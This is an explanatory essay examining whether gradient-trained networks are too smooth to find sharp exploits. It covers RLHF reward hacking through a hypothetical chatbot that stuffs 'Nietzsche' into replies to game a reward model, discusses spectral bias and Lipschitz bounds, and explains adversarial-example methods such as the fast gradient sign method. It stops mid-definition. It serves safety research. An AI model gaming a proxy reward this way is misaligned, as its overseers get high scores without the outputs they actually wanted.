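# Adversarial examples and the claim that trained neural networks are too smooth to contain or find sharp exploits

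## The argument from smoothness and the objection to it

An adversarial example is an input built through search to make a machine-learning model err, even though a person sees nothing in it to justify the error. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint to notice.

Many people worry about AI systems that optimize a flawed objective, one that only roughly matches what their designers want, because the answers that score best on it may be terrible. Some writers think current training methods reduce this danger. They argue that these methods favour smooth functions, whose output changes gradually from one situation to the next, and that a smooth function will tend to miss the odd, extreme answers that make a flawed objective dangerous. The standard objection is that networks trained by the same methods are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs they get badly wrong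 despite handling almost identical ones well.

### A chatbot trained against a learned score

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It turns one set of numbers (the pixels of an image, or a coded piece of text) into another (a probability for each label, or for each possible next word). To train it, engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the output is from what they wanted. They compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. They then move all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat the process many times. They usually use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of the training data.

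A policy is a network that maps a situation to an action. For a chatbot, the situation $s$ is a prompt and the action $a$ is a reply.

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a student who builds a chatbot for the web page of a course on nineteenth-century philosophy. To improve it, the student asks some classmates to rate sample replies, and uses the ratings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how people would score any reply. The student then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. But the classmates all belong to the university's Nietzsche society, so the reward model gives a high score to any text that contains the word "Nietzsche".

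The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the good answers about philosophy that the student wants. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) writes the true reward as $R^*(s,a)$ and the proxy as $\widetilde{R}(s,a)$. The designers want a policy with a high average $R^*$, but they cannot measure it, so they train the policy to raise the average $\widetilde{R}$ instead. A reward model usually learns $\widetilde{R}$ from comparisons in which a rater picks the better of two replies. The usual assumption is that the rater prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ with probability $\sigma(R^*(s,a_1) - R^*(s,a_0))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so a larger difference in quality makes the choice more predictable.

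Reward hacking happens when a policy gets a high proxy score for replies that are not good. The philosophy chatbot would do it by working Nietzsche into every answer. In real chatbots it can look like repetition, excessive length or an exaggerated style, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, argues more generally that proxies that look approximately fine at first will break down under a lot of optimization pressure.

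### Direct and amortized optimization

How strongly a system optimizes its proxy depends partly on how it finds answers. Beren Millidge distinguished two ways of doing this in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post he wrote while at the AI safety company Conjecture.

A direct optimizer computes each answer from scratch by searching for the action $a$ that maximizes $\widetilde{R}(s,a)$ in the current situation $s$. A chess engine with tree search, for example, explores the possible moves and replies from the current position, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and plays the move that leads to the best outcome. Given more time, it searches deeper.

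An amortized optimizer does its optimization beforehand, during training. Engineers train a network on many positions paired with good moves, and during a game the network takes in a position and outputs a move in a single pass, without looking ahead. Training maximizes over the network's parameters, across the whole training set. The optimizer is called amortized because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many later answers, each of which needs little computation of its own.

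The philosophy student could use the same reward model in two ways. She could leave the chatbot as it is, have it write a thousand replies to every prompt, and show only the one with the highest score. This is direct optimization, and engineers call this method best-of-n sampling. Or she could train the chatbot against the reward model until its first reply tends to score well, which is amortized optimization.

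Millidge expects direct optimizers and amortized systems to behave differently in new situations. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring answer wherever it lies, so its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized system with unlimited computing power converges on the best estimate of what solutions look like, given its training data. If the data give little probability to dangerous actions, a better network should take them less often, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly. Millidge therefore thinks the behaviour of amortized systems in unfamiliar situations will concentrate around their previous behaviour. He gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book is in the training data, so a better model will only produce a better version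 of what people today would guess.

This reasoning fits a network trained on a fixed set of good solutions better than it fits the philosophy chatbot. The chatbot generates its own replies during training, and the proxy determines which of them become more likely. Millidge writes that such agents repeat and generalize behaviour that led to reward in the past. If a few early replies happened to mention Nietzsche, that is part of the past behaviour the finished chatbot will stay close to.

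Many systems combine amortized and direct optimization. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ran a tree search guided by trained networks that suggested moves and judged positions. Millidge thinks a mostly amortized mixture is the most likely design for advanced AI, though he is unsure. He also allows that training might produce a network that searches internally. He thought this would be hard to fit into one fixed-length pass, but easier when a model writes text and then reads it back. He described "chain of thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps, as a very basic form of planning. A model that reasons at length before it answers is therefore partly a direct optimizer, so arguments about amortized policies only partly apply to it.

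### The argument in four steps

No single author seems to have set out the whole argument from smoothness. It takes several writers to supply the pieces, and some of them would reject the conclusion. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Gradient training favours smooth functions.
2. A trained policy is such a function.
3. The dangerous exploits of a proxy are narrow, extreme optima, small regions where the score shoots up.
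4. A trained policy will therefore tend to miss them.

Work on "spectral bias" supports the claim about gradient training. Mathematicians can break a function down into slow waves and fast waves, and *Spectral methods* (2026) credits two groups with finding, at about the same time, that networks learn the slow ones first. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers train a network to fit a one-dimensional curve and track the remaining error. The slow part of the error vanishes quickly, while the fast part often persists after the total loss has stopped falling. The effect is weaker in networks built from units that allow kinks. This is only one sense of "smooth", and a one-dimensional curve is much simpler than the behaviour of a chatbot.

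The second step draws on Millidge's picture of an amortized policy. He argues from training data and generalization, not from smoothness. Smoothness is relevant because a smooth policy, given a prompt that falls between two similar training prompts, cannot produce a reply completely different from the replies to both.

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* offers an intuition for the claim that exploits are narrow. Using a few words more often should not greatly change the quality of a chatbot's writing. If a small change to the policy greatly changes its score, the score is probably flawed. On this view, a reward-hacking policy is in a "sharp region", where it scores far higher than the policies most similar to it.

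Ackermann and colleagues argue likewise that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy, and they prove a result about it. Suppose that moving a reply by a distance $\delta$ can change its true reward by at most $L\delta$, for some constant $L$. If the proxy differs by more than $K$ between two replies no further apart than $\delta$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, then the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. Let $P$ be the probability that two replies drawn from the policy form such a pair. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences between the policy's replies then exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

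$$2\,(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta))^2\,P.$$

The theorem shows that sharp places in the proxy are errors. The argument from smoothness depends on the converse, that the dangerous errors are sharp, which does not follow. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy might also have flat maxima that are wrong, although they saw none in their experiments. They add that distance between two pieces of text is hard to define.

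Neither source supports the conclusion. Both propose changing the training method because ordinary training reached and exploited sharp optima in their experiments.

The argument is also in tension with itself when the proxy is a reward model, because a reward model is also a network produced by gradient training. If such training favours smooth functions, the reward model should have few narrow peaks and its errors should mostly be broad, which contradicts the claim that exploits are narrow. A defender could reply that networks are smooth on typical inputs and jagged elsewhere, but that would apply to the policy too, so the argument would give no assurance about unusual inputs.

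A more modest version of the argument avoids some of this trouble. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, another LessWrong post, recounts the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic human faces, without leaving out the nostrils as a programmer listing the parts of a face by hand might. Such a generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that some face detector scores highest. Someone could hope that a policy trained to act well will likewise produce typical good actions. But the post points out that a function that judges nearly all natural inputs correctly is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones.

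### Adversarial examples and the forum objection

The gradients that make networks trainable also make them easy to fool. Training computes how the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes as each pixel changes, then makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker in the combination that raises the loss fastest. Each change has little effect, but there are very many pixels and the changes all raise the loss, so their effects add up.

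Christian Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. They took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the network $f$ gave $f(x+r) = l$. According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), the researchers picked the pictures for one well-known figure at random, and the network labelled every altered version an ostrich. The altered images often fool other networks, including ones with a different design that learned from different data. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took this as a sign of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms".

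People concerned with AI safety soon connected adversarial examples with proxies. Sören Mind (2017), in *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, considered an AI that uses a neural network to estimate how good a state of the world is, and then changes the world to raise the estimate. He called this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples". In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned. He meant inputs that look ordinary but are not labelled as intended, and that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher he was answering, thought the most likely explanation for such inputs was that networks lacked capacity. Classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, and he thought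 that with enough of both, training on altered images would probably work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces the exchange.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raised the objection to smoothness in a comment on *Evidence Sets*, a post published on the Alignment Forum on 16 December 2021. The post listed tendencies that its author believed neural networks to have, including a "gradual change bias". According to the post, a single SGD update does not dramatically alter a network's decisions, so nobody need fear that an advanced AI will switch abruptly from one strategy to another during training. Branwen replied that small causes often have large effects in physics, and that engineers build some networks precisely so that a small update or a few words of prompt will change their behaviour a great deal. He also held that adversarial examples should lead to "extreme doubt" about any claim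 that networks are smooth. If a tiny change to some pixels can turn "cat" into "dog", he asked, why couldn't an SGD update, which can alter every parameter at once, also change a network's decisions dramatically?

*Evidence Sets* no longer makes the claim and now lists it among the mistakes at the end of the post, with the note "Probably not true".

Branwen's question moves from small changes in the input to small changes in the parameters, which are different but related. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$. Altering the image by $r$ then changes the result by $Wr$. Adding the matrix $(Wr)x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to $W$ produces the same change without altering the image, and this addition is no larger relative to $W$ than $r$ is relative to $x$. So if a tiny adversarial change to an image exists, so does a tiny change to the parameters that spoils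 the answer on that image. But SGD's steps are computed to lower the loss on a batch of training data, not to produce that change, and adversarial images don't measure how often such steps upset behaviour elsewhere. They are much better evidence about how a trained network responds to its inputs, which is what the argument from smoothness concerns.

Another commenter on the post predicted that adversarial examples were an accident of current network design, and that networks with sparser and less noisy internal signals would resist them about as well as animal vision does. The post's author doubted this, replying that ordinary networks already filter out random noise quite well, whereas an adversarial example is the worst case that a search can find. A network can therefore be smooth in nearly every direction from nearly every input and still have a few directions in which a tiny step changes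 the output sharply.

### Where the objection bears

Adversarial examples threaten the argument from smoothness in two places, the proxy and the policy.

A reward model can fail in the same ways as an image classifier. Some replies will get a high score that no reader would endorse, and there may be far more of them, spread over wider regions, than the argument assumes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a reward model may be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from, yet optimization can concentrate on the replies where its error is large and positive. In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Millidge himself wrote that a planner with an imperfect reward model effectively acts as its adversary, because finding unfamiliar inputs for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward is often easier than solving the actual problem. He thought that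 direct optimizers suffer more from this, since they must score every hypothetical plan they consider, while an amortized agent needs scores only for what it actually experiences. He also expected a planner that exploits these errors to chase noise in the reward model and act incoherently, rather than pursue a coherent alien goal.

Training a policy against a reward model may be enough of a search to find errors the policy can exploit. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out that when one network supplies the feedback for training another, exploiting the first is part of the second's training objective. The adversary can then be SGD itself, "a relatively stupid optimization process". Experiments are needed to determine whether SGD finds these errors. The existence of adversarial images doesn't settle the question, because attackers find those images by following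 the gradient with respect to the input, and policies learn in a different way.

The policy itself may also be erratic. Even with a perfect reward model, the finished chatbot could give an absurd or harmful reply to some peculiar prompt, just as a classifier trained on correct labels can call a slightly altered photograph an ostrich. Smooth internal values would not rule this out. Branwen's comment describes a network that assigns values of 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 to two actions, one catastrophic and one wonderful, and takes whichever is higher. However gradually the values vary, a tiny change would still reverse the decision. The *Evidence Sets* author replied that smoothness should be measured in the network's probabilities before the final choice, where a jump from 0.9% to 51% for the catastrophic action would be alarming but a shift in the seventh decimal place would not. That is a fair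 measure of smoothness, but the harm comes from the action the network takes.

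## What it means for a network to be smooth

The argument from smoothness begins with the claim that gradient training favours smooth functions. In mathematics, a smooth function is usually one that can be differentiated many times, but such a function can still change sharply over a tiny distance. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". The term covers at least four properties, and a network can have one without the others.

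### Four definitions

The Lipschitz constant measures how steep a function gets. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, call a function $f$ globally $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert \le K\,\lVert u-v\rVert \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } v.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the global Lipschitz constant. For a differentiable function with a single output, it equals the greatest length of the gradient anywhere. A local Lipschitz constant is defined the same way, but only within some region, such as the neighbourhood of one photograph. The function $x^2$ has no global constant, because it gets steeper without limit, but between $-1$ and $1$ its local constant is 2.

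Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. For a function of one variable it is $|f''(x)|$, so $x^2$ has a curvature of 2 everywhere. With many inputs it is

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\bigl|v^\top\nabla^2 f(x)\,v\bigr|,$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $v$ is a direction. Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,x)$. A network of this kind consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its curvature is zero inside each piece and all the bending happens at the joins.

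Frequency describes how quickly a function oscillates. Up to a constant factor, one can write $f(x)=\int \tilde f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}\,dk$, a sum of waves in which $\tilde f(k)$ gives the size of the wave with frequency $k$. The function has low frequency content if the waves above some cutoff $k_0$ make up only a small share $\varepsilon$ of the total:

$$\int_{\lVert k\rVert>k_0}|\tilde f(k)|^2\,dk\;\le\;\varepsilon\int|\tilde f(k)|^2\,dk.$$

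In $\sin(2x)+0.1\sin(50x)$, for example, the fast wave accounts for about 1% of the total.

Noise stability measures how much of a function survives when random noise disturbs the whole input at once. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, draw an input $X$ from a normal distribution and mix it with fresh noise $Z$ to get $Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$, where $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The stability is then

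$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)].$$

Dividing this by $\mathbb{E}[f(X)^2]$ gives the share that survives the noise. For $f(x)=x$, that share is $\rho$. More generally, $f$ can be broken into polynomial parts, with degree playing the role of frequency. The noise multiplies the contribution of the degree-$j$ part by $\rho^j$, so higher-degree parts shrink more. If $f$ multiplies 50 coordinates together and $\rho=0.9$, only about 0.5% survives.

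These properties come apart even in functions of one variable.

| Function | Steepest slope | Greatest curvature | Frequency | Share surviving noise ($\rho=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100x$ | 100 | 0 | does not oscillate | 0.99 |
| $0.001\sin(1000x)$ | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | almost 0 |
| $x+e^{-500000x^2}$ | about 608 | 1,000,000 | mostly low, with a faint tail past 1,000 | about 0.99 |

The steep line has no curvature. The ripple has a high frequency, but adding it to another function would change no value by more than a thousandth. The last function is a gentle line with a narrow peak of height 1 at zero. Random noise rarely moves an input onto the peak, so the function is about as stable under noise as a line without one, and the peak adds almost nothing to its frequency content. The peak is detectable only from the function's slope and curvature. Noise stability is an average over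 inputs and disturbances, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere. A narrow peak is also the kind of exploit that, according to the argument from smoothness, a trained policy will miss.

### What training favours

Most of the evidence concerns spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slow waves before fast ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves and found that it learned the slower waves first even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest. They then trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart, with a wave added to the correct answers. A slow wave hurt performance on new digits, but when the wave was fast, the network learned the digits first and the wave later. Part of their explanation is that a fast wave of a given size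 needs steep slopes and therefore large weights, and gradient descent increases weights only gradually.

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) discusses a theoretical result that the time a simple network needs to learn a wave grows with the square of the wave's frequency. A wave with ten times the frequency would take a hundred times as long to learn.

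These results show that a network will reach a slow solution first if one fits the data, but not that it will stay there when fitting the data requires a faster one. They also reveal little about how networks behave on inputs unlike the training data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their data on a flower-shaped curve in a plane and found that the bias toward slow functions weakened as they added petals, because a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a winding curve. In one test, they trained two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve but disagreed widely elsewhere in the plane.

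Image classifiers show the bias too, though unevenly. An image has thousands of pixels, too many for a full frequency analysis, so in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) gradually blended one image into another and recorded how the network's output changed. During training, the output came to vary more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks. A good classifier is therefore smooth within a class and sharp at the border between classes, where a small change to the image can alter the label.

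Whether gradient descent causes the bias is less clear. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that the bias also appears with other training algorithms, such as L-BFGS. The AI researcher Quintin Pope wrote in a LessWrong roundup of papers that he was surprised to learn that changing a network's units can remove the bias, and that the network still works well on some tasks. *Position* (2026), which calls for a science of how networks train, suggests that the real bias may be towards whatever patterns are most common in the data, and that natural data contain many slow ones.

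A related bias, toward learning simple things first, depends on the choice of optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealized version of Muon, a recent alternative to the usual optimizers. In a two-layer linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while the idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed. These components are not frequencies, but the result means we can't assume that every network trained with gradients learns simple things first. Muon is also used in practice, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a model with a trillion parameters using a variant of it.

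The evidence on noise stability comes from language models. Haris and colleagues measured how strongly each of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) affected the output of three models. Every token had some influence, but only five to ten had a large one. From the stability of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, they calculated that parts of degree 15 or more make up at most 0.02 of the total, so the trained models are simple in this average sense. But when they trained a small model to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, its stability fell steadily. It stayed high only when they added a term to the loss that rewarded stability, and the model then reached high accuracy in about 75% fewer steps.

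The Lipschitz constant also grows during training, which counts against the argument. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the steepest slope at any training input, and the upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. In a network with layers 256 units wide, training raised the lower bound 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. In one with layers 65,536 units wide, it raised them 40-fold and 10-fold. The constant also grew in two large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane, the slope was greatest near the borders between classes.

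Some of this growth is unavoidable. If two inputs a distance $r$ apart need scores that differ by $m$, a function must have a Lipschitz constant of at least $m/r$ to fit both. An untrained network doesn't have to fit any data. A defender of the argument could therefore ask for a comparison between networks that all fit the data, and such comparisons give the argument more support. Khromov and Singh found that once networks are large enough to fit their training data exactly, wider ones are less steep. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found the same pattern in image classifiers, with the steepest networks near the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Rosca's doctoral thesis, *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), finds that the finite size of gradient descent's steps can itself act as a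 mild penalty on steepness, although her measure of steepness still rises during training.

### Smooth by what measure of distance

A Lipschitz constant compares a change in output with the distance between two inputs, so it depends on how that distance is measured. Two common choices for images are the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the pixels, and the largest change to any single pixel. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that, for untrained networks with $d$ inputs, the constant grows like $\sqrt d$ under the Euclidean distance and like $d$ under the largest-change distance. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the second constant is roughly 388 times larger for the same network. A faint change to every pixel is tiny under the largest-change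 distance but adds up to a large Euclidean distance.

Neither measure matches what people see. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, yet it looks the same. Closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 changes few pixels but turns it into an 8. Text has the same problem, since adding "not" to a request changes one word and reverses its meaning. A chatbot whose response barely changed when one word changed would handle that request badly.

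Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and also insensitive to a wide range of changes that matter, which leaves "vast regions in input space" open to attack. Part of the work used invertible networks, whose input can be recovered exactly from their full internal output. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of reading notes, explains that one can start from an image and construct a different, plausible one that gets exactly the same scores for every label. The network is perfectly smooth between the two, and wrong about at least one of them if they show different things. Jacobsen and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the usual training loss for classifiers, which does not push a network to use every relevant feature once a few are enough to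 get the label right.

Forcing a network to be smoother can make it more likely to miss changes in what a picture shows. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more easily fooled than ordinary classifiers by changes to an image's meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains that the pixel distances used in this training only crudely approximate visual similarity, so a network trained too hard to ignore small distances will also ignore small changes that alter what the picture shows.

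A very low Lipschitz constant can also reduce accuracy. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models with 145 million parameters while capping how far each layer could stretch its input. A model with a guaranteed constant below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only by letting the guaranteed bound rise to $10^{264}$. That bound greatly overstates how steep the model is, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched its input as much as possible at once. On one batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in this model and 148,480 in the ordinary one.

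Making a network smoother does not always make it less accurate. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that was as accurate as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,618.8, and more resistant to attack. Both were only about 45% accurate, so this doesn't settle whether a strong classifier could have such a low bound. Rosca and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy also depends on the method. Capping the steepness of every layer severely reduced a small network's accuracy, while penalizing steep slopes only near the training data did not. The second method lets the network be steep away from the data, so it offers less protection on unusual inputs.

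### Smooth in the input and smooth in the weights

Much of the research on what SGD favours is about smoothness in the parameters, not the input. Several papers in Pope's roundup find that SGD drifts towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the training loss. The randomness of its batches and the size of its steps both contribute to this drift.

The two kinds of smoothness are linked. A small change to the first layer's weights can have the same effect as a small change to the image. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the effect of changing weights deeper in a network also depends on how sensitive the later layers are to their input. Rahaman and colleagues found another link. When they added random changes to the weights of a trained network, the fast waves in its output broke down well before the slow ones. Fast waves seem to need finely tuned weights,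 which occupy only a small volume of parameter space.

Something similar may explain why transformers, the networks behind current language models, struggle to learn some functions they can represent. One such function is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise, so flipping any bit flips the answer. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites Hahn and Rofin's finding that such sensitive functions lie in sharp regions of weight space.

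None of this gives much assurance about unusual inputs. SGD favours flat regions of the training loss, which is an average over the training data. Suppose that a small change to the weights would ruin a network's answer on one strange photograph but leave its answers on the training images unchanged. The training loss would not change either, so the region would count as flat. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* connects the curvature of the loss to steepness in the input, but only on the training set.

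### Smooth scores and abrupt choices

Branwen's example of two nearly tied actions showed that a choice can flip even when the values behind it vary gradually. How far the input must move before that happens depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose that the scores of two actions each have a Lipschitz constant of at most $K$, and that the leading action is ahead by $m$. The gap between them can shrink at a rate of at most $2K$, so the order cannot change until the input has moved a distance of at least

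$$\frac{m}{2K}.$$

Rosca and colleagues describe a guarantee of this form for classifiers. Researchers have used it to make networks more robust by widening the gap relative to the Lipschitz constant. But the guarantee offers little protection when the gap is small. In Branwen's example the gap is only 0.0000002, so with $K=1$ the guarantee covers a distance of one ten-millionth.

Chatbots often avoid the jump by choosing the next token at random. They use a function called softmax to turn the scores of possible tokens into probabilities, then draw a token according to those probabilities. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½, so the probabilities change at most half as fast as the scores. Engineers can divide the scores by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax, which makes the constant $1/(2T)$. As $T$ approaches zero, the constant grows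 without limit and the probability of picking the top token approaches 1.

Choosing actions at random makes the policy smoother but doesn't make it safe. If Branwen's two actions were the only options, a policy that chose between them in this way would take the catastrophic one about half the time, both before and after the tiny change. Long replies add another difficulty because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Two nearly identical prompts may give nearly identical probabilities for the first word, but if two words are almost equally likely, the replies can start differently and then diverge.

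### The evidence and what the conclusion needs

The claim that gradient training favours smooth functions has good support if "smooth" means that networks learn patterns that vary slowly before those that vary quickly. It has some support if "smooth" means that a trained language model changes little, on average, under random noise, though training tends to reduce that stability. It has much less support if "smooth" means having a small Lipschitz constant. Training makes networks steeper, and the best evidence for the claim in this sense is that very large networks are less steep than ones that only just fit their data.

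The safety conclusion needs the local Lipschitz notion of smoothness. For a policy to be unable to jump to an extreme action in a rare situation, its output must change slowly around every situation it could meet, including those unlike its training data. The measure of distance between situations must also reflect the differences that matter, and the final choice must not rest on a near-tie between actions. A preference for low frequencies does not guarantee any of this, since a narrow peak adds almost nothing to a function's frequency content.

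A policy that met all these conditions could still exploit its proxy if it did so on every input. For example, the philosophy student's chatbot could answer every prompt with the same paragraph about Nietzsche, and its Lipschitz constant would be zero.

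## Why a smooth function can still have adversarial examples

A linear function never bends or oscillates, so by most definitions it is as smooth as a function can be. But if it adds up thousands of pixel values, changes too faint to see can still reverse its sign. Several explanations of adversarial examples build on this fact, and some imply that adversarial examples arise partly because training tends to produce simple functions.

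### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too close to linear. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Consider a score $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$ computed from $d$ pixel values, where a positive score means one label and a negative score means another. An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Changing pixel $i$ by $\eta_i$ moves the score by $w_i\eta_i$, which is largest when $\eta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_i$. If the attacker does this for every pixel, the score moves by

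$$\max_{|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|.$$

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by $\varepsilon$. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the worst change is about $\varepsilon s d\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and the typical random change is about $\varepsilon s\sqrt d$. The worst case is therefore larger by a factor of

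$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072 and the factor is about 44. For a 224 by 224 image, $d$ is 150,528 and the factor is about 310.

For the larger image, we can scale the weights so that the score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the Euclidean distance. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and are typically about 0.5, random weights will usually give a score within about 0.5 of zero. Digital images usually store 256 levels of brightness for each colour. Moving every value up or down one level at random typically changes the score by 0.004, too little to affect the label, but moving each value one level in the worst direction changes the score by 1.2, which is enough to reverse the label.

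This score has no curvature and barely reacts to random noise. Its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is only 1, but the image has a Euclidean length of about 194, so a change of 0.5, about a quarter of one percent of that length, can bring the score to zero. Under the largest-change distance, the Lipschitz constant is about 310.

Real networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, such as ReLU units, because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss $J$ as a straight line near each image and changed the image by

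$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

which needs only one gradient computation. They called this the fast gradient sign method. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method finds the exact worst case, changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered in this way. Training such a network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, since the error rate under attack was still 86.2%. Random noise almost never points in the direction that does the damage.

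The linear account also helps explain why an image built to fool one network often fools another. If different networks resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues built images to fool a deep network and tested a linear classifier on them. When both models misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Strongly nonlinear networks were less confident when attacks fooled them. A shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds only to inputs near a particular point, got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. The researchers then tried deeper networks with similar units, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted its training data poorly when they trained it with SGD. They concluded that models that are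 easy to optimize are also easy to perturb, which would mean that the near-linearity that makes gradient training work also makes the trained networks vulnerable.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disproves the strict version of the account, which implies that an image and its altered version lie on the same linear piece of a ReLU network. They lay on different pieces, and the network bent more often along the direction of attack than along random directions. But an attack can succeed without the network being exactly linear, as long as its slope keeps pointing in roughly the same direction, and the success of a one-step attack suggests that it often does.

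### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to change

The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks learn from faint patterns that really help predict the label.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

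$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0.$$

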